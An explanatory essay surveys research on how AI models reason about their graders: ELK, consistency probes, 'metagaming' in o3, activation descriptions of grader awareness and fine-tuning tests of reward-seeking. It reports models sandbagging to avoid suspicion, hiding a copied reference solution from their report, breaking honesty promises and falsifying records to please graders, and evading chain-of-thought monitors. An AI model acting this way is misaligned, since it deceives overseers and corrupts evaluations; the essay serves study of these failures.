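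The three researchers counted a training method as a failure if it produced the wrong reporter in even one plausible case. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that failed in this way, which was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict from the visible evidence. The reward was meant to favor a direct translator, whose answers vary with hidden events, over a human simulator, whose answers depend only on what a person can see. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers that a person would consider possible.

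Burns, Ye and colleagues tried a different approach in 2022, which avoids human labels. They look for a probe, a simple function of a language model's internal activity, that gives consistent answers to a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. The probe minimises

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from answering 50% to everything. This loss removes the direct pressure to copy people's errors. But a person who is confidently wrong is just as consistent as one who is confidently right. If the probe assigns a probability of 0.95 to the diamond being safe and 0.05 to it being stolen, the loss is 0.0025 whether or not the diamond is there. So a probe that reads off what people would believe can do as well as one that reads off what the model represents as true.

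A reply posted under *Article review*, a LessWrong discussion of this work, argues that training doesn't automatically produce a policy that exploits every flaw in a reward, because rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network and the result depends on which ones are there. The human simulator's lower loss is a reason to expect training to favour it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A reporter might learn direct translation from easy cases and treat the occasional human error as noise.

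### Reasoning about graders

Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives researchers some evidence of whether the models consider their graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3, one of the company's reasoning models, during a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, such as about what hidden tests will check.

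During training, metagaming increased in both capability and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where its length stayed about the same.

The incentives in a scenario mattered too. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training when the researchers told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when a score below the threshold would.

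Later training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. The table compares the last snapshot from the earlier stretch with the released model.

| Scenario | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task that tempts the model to claim success | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| A quiz where a high score has bad consequences for the model | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
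| Records that the model has a reason to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model stopped considering oversight or only stopped writing about it. They note that metagaming isn't harmful in itself and occurs alongside both good and bad behaviour. It was rare in ordinary use, with confirmed cases in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

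Coding seems to encourage reasoning about grading, perhaps because code often has to pass tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the models mentioned being graded more often in agentic coding tasks than in alignment environments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that a group of OpenAI agents seemed to focus mainly on how their evaluation's scorer worked.

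#### Reading intent from the traces

Some traces are fairly explicit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of a Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to a task's correct labels and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

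Most of the traces are harder to interpret. The o3 snapshots used "reward", "grade" and "score" loosely, and sometimes referred to the same situation as both training and evaluation. Only by reading many transcripts did the researchers discover that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to mean oversight outside the scenario. They concluded that the traces don't directly show why the model took misaligned actions. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique on LessWrong, disputes their interpretation of some transcripts.

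A model can also act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two o3 snapshots reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without written reasoning about graders. A model may also mention hidden tests and then write the program it would have written anyway.

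### Grader awareness inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a way to put these into words. One copy of Claude learns to turn an activation into a short description, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. An accurate reconstruction suggests the description has captured much of the information. But researchers can't check the description directly, because nobody knows independently what an activation encodes.

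Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applies the method to reinforcement learning coding environments. The researchers generated descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and had a Claude model judge whether they indicated awareness of a grader. They distinguished nominal awareness, a passive belief that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

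Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in environments that Anthropic had classified as high-risk for fooling a model judge. In those environments, both exploitative and nominal awareness increased during training, but nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes.

In another example, a coding agent found the reference solution in its project's version history and used it. The agent presented this as ordinary engineering in its written reasoning and didn't mention the solution in its final report. Descriptions of its activations referred to making the choice look like good practice rather than an attempt to match the grader.

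To test whether grader awareness affects behaviour, the researchers compared activations for a neutral prompt about writing code with activations for prompts that mentioned grading. They then pushed the model's activations away from grading as it worked. With this change, the model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. The researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

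Grader awareness therefore caused some of the model's habits, but those the researchers found were mostly superficial. They also found less grader awareness in deployment than in the high-risk training environments, so behaviour that depends on it may not carry over to ordinary use. They ran these analyses on a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

The descriptions of Claude's activations can be wrong, and one Claude model wrote them while another judged them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post about an earlier model, warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. As a partial check that didn't rely on written descriptions, Anthropic measured how closely activations resembled those produced by prompts about grading. The resemblance was stronger in transcripts that the first method had flagged,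 which supports the finding.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, look for cases where the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers, and measure it by changing those beliefs.

They fine-tune two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a coding feature, such as double quotation marks, and developers prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. If the first copy uses the feature in a share $p_1$ of its programs and the second in a share $p_2$, the gap between them in log odds is

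$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The developers' preferences and the grader's must conflict, because a model that wants to help developers might otherwise infer their preferences from the grader's. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a coding style required by EU law. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and adopted the style. Describing both preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a conflict as a test and choose the answer they expect the evaluator to want.

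The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target for all three. They then applied it to snapshots of o3 from before safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while gaps between the other authorities changed little.

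Another test involved something more serious than quotation marks. The model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| o3 snapshot | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

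In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The late snapshot mostly lied when it believed the grader would reward lying, even though its developers wanted honesty. Explicitly training another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

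This is stronger evidence than a trace that mentions a grader, because the researchers changed the belief and observed a change in behaviour. But the documents may have differed in an unnoticed way that made one authority more persuasive, and the results for o3 come from snapshots without safety training, tested on a narrow range of tasks. The measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Both would follow the grader while it was monitoring them, but they might behave differently once it could no longer affect them.

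### Should systems model people at all?

A learner with no information about people would have much more difficulty predicting their verdicts. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into safe systems that don't model people. Their main reason is that people need to be able to check a system's work independently.

Suppose an AI proposes designs for a city's transport network, and half of them are good. Reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, so an approved design is good 90% of the time. Now suppose the AI has learned what reviewers look for, and they approve 80% of its bad designs. An approved design is now good only 53% of the time, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

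Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system which models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. The knowledge it uses to predict what people want would help it find their mistakes and loopholes. A bug in such a system could therefore do more harm than one in a system that models only puzzles. They add that detailed models of people might themselves deserve moral concern.

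They acknowledge the drawbacks. Much of what people want from AI is hard to specify without referring to people, and even a transport problem contains information about the passengers. When people inspect and correct a learner's reasoning, they also give it evidence of what they notice, but without such oversight it may develop bad reasoning that nobody catches.

Garrabrant and Rohin Shah disagree about how to weigh these risks. Garrabrant thinks both deserve some effort, and that researchers have neglected ways to avoid modelling people. Shah doubts there is a plausible route to success with very little human modelling, so he would put far more work into oversight. But he favours steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering, which require less knowledge of people than sales or marketing.

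How much a language model models people is now mostly a matter of degree, because it learns from human-written text, which already contains a great deal about how people judge and what persuades them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in an artificial virtual world would be less likely to model people, but such a system would be of little use for most of what people ask of chatbots.

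Developers can keep some checks out of training, so that a model gets less practice at passing them. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5's activations during training but didn't use the monitors' scores as a reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a chain of thought or an internal probe may teach a model to avoid detection. Even checks kept out of training aren't fully independent, because developers who keep revising a system until it passes can end up selecting one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than that from directly optimising against a model of human approval.
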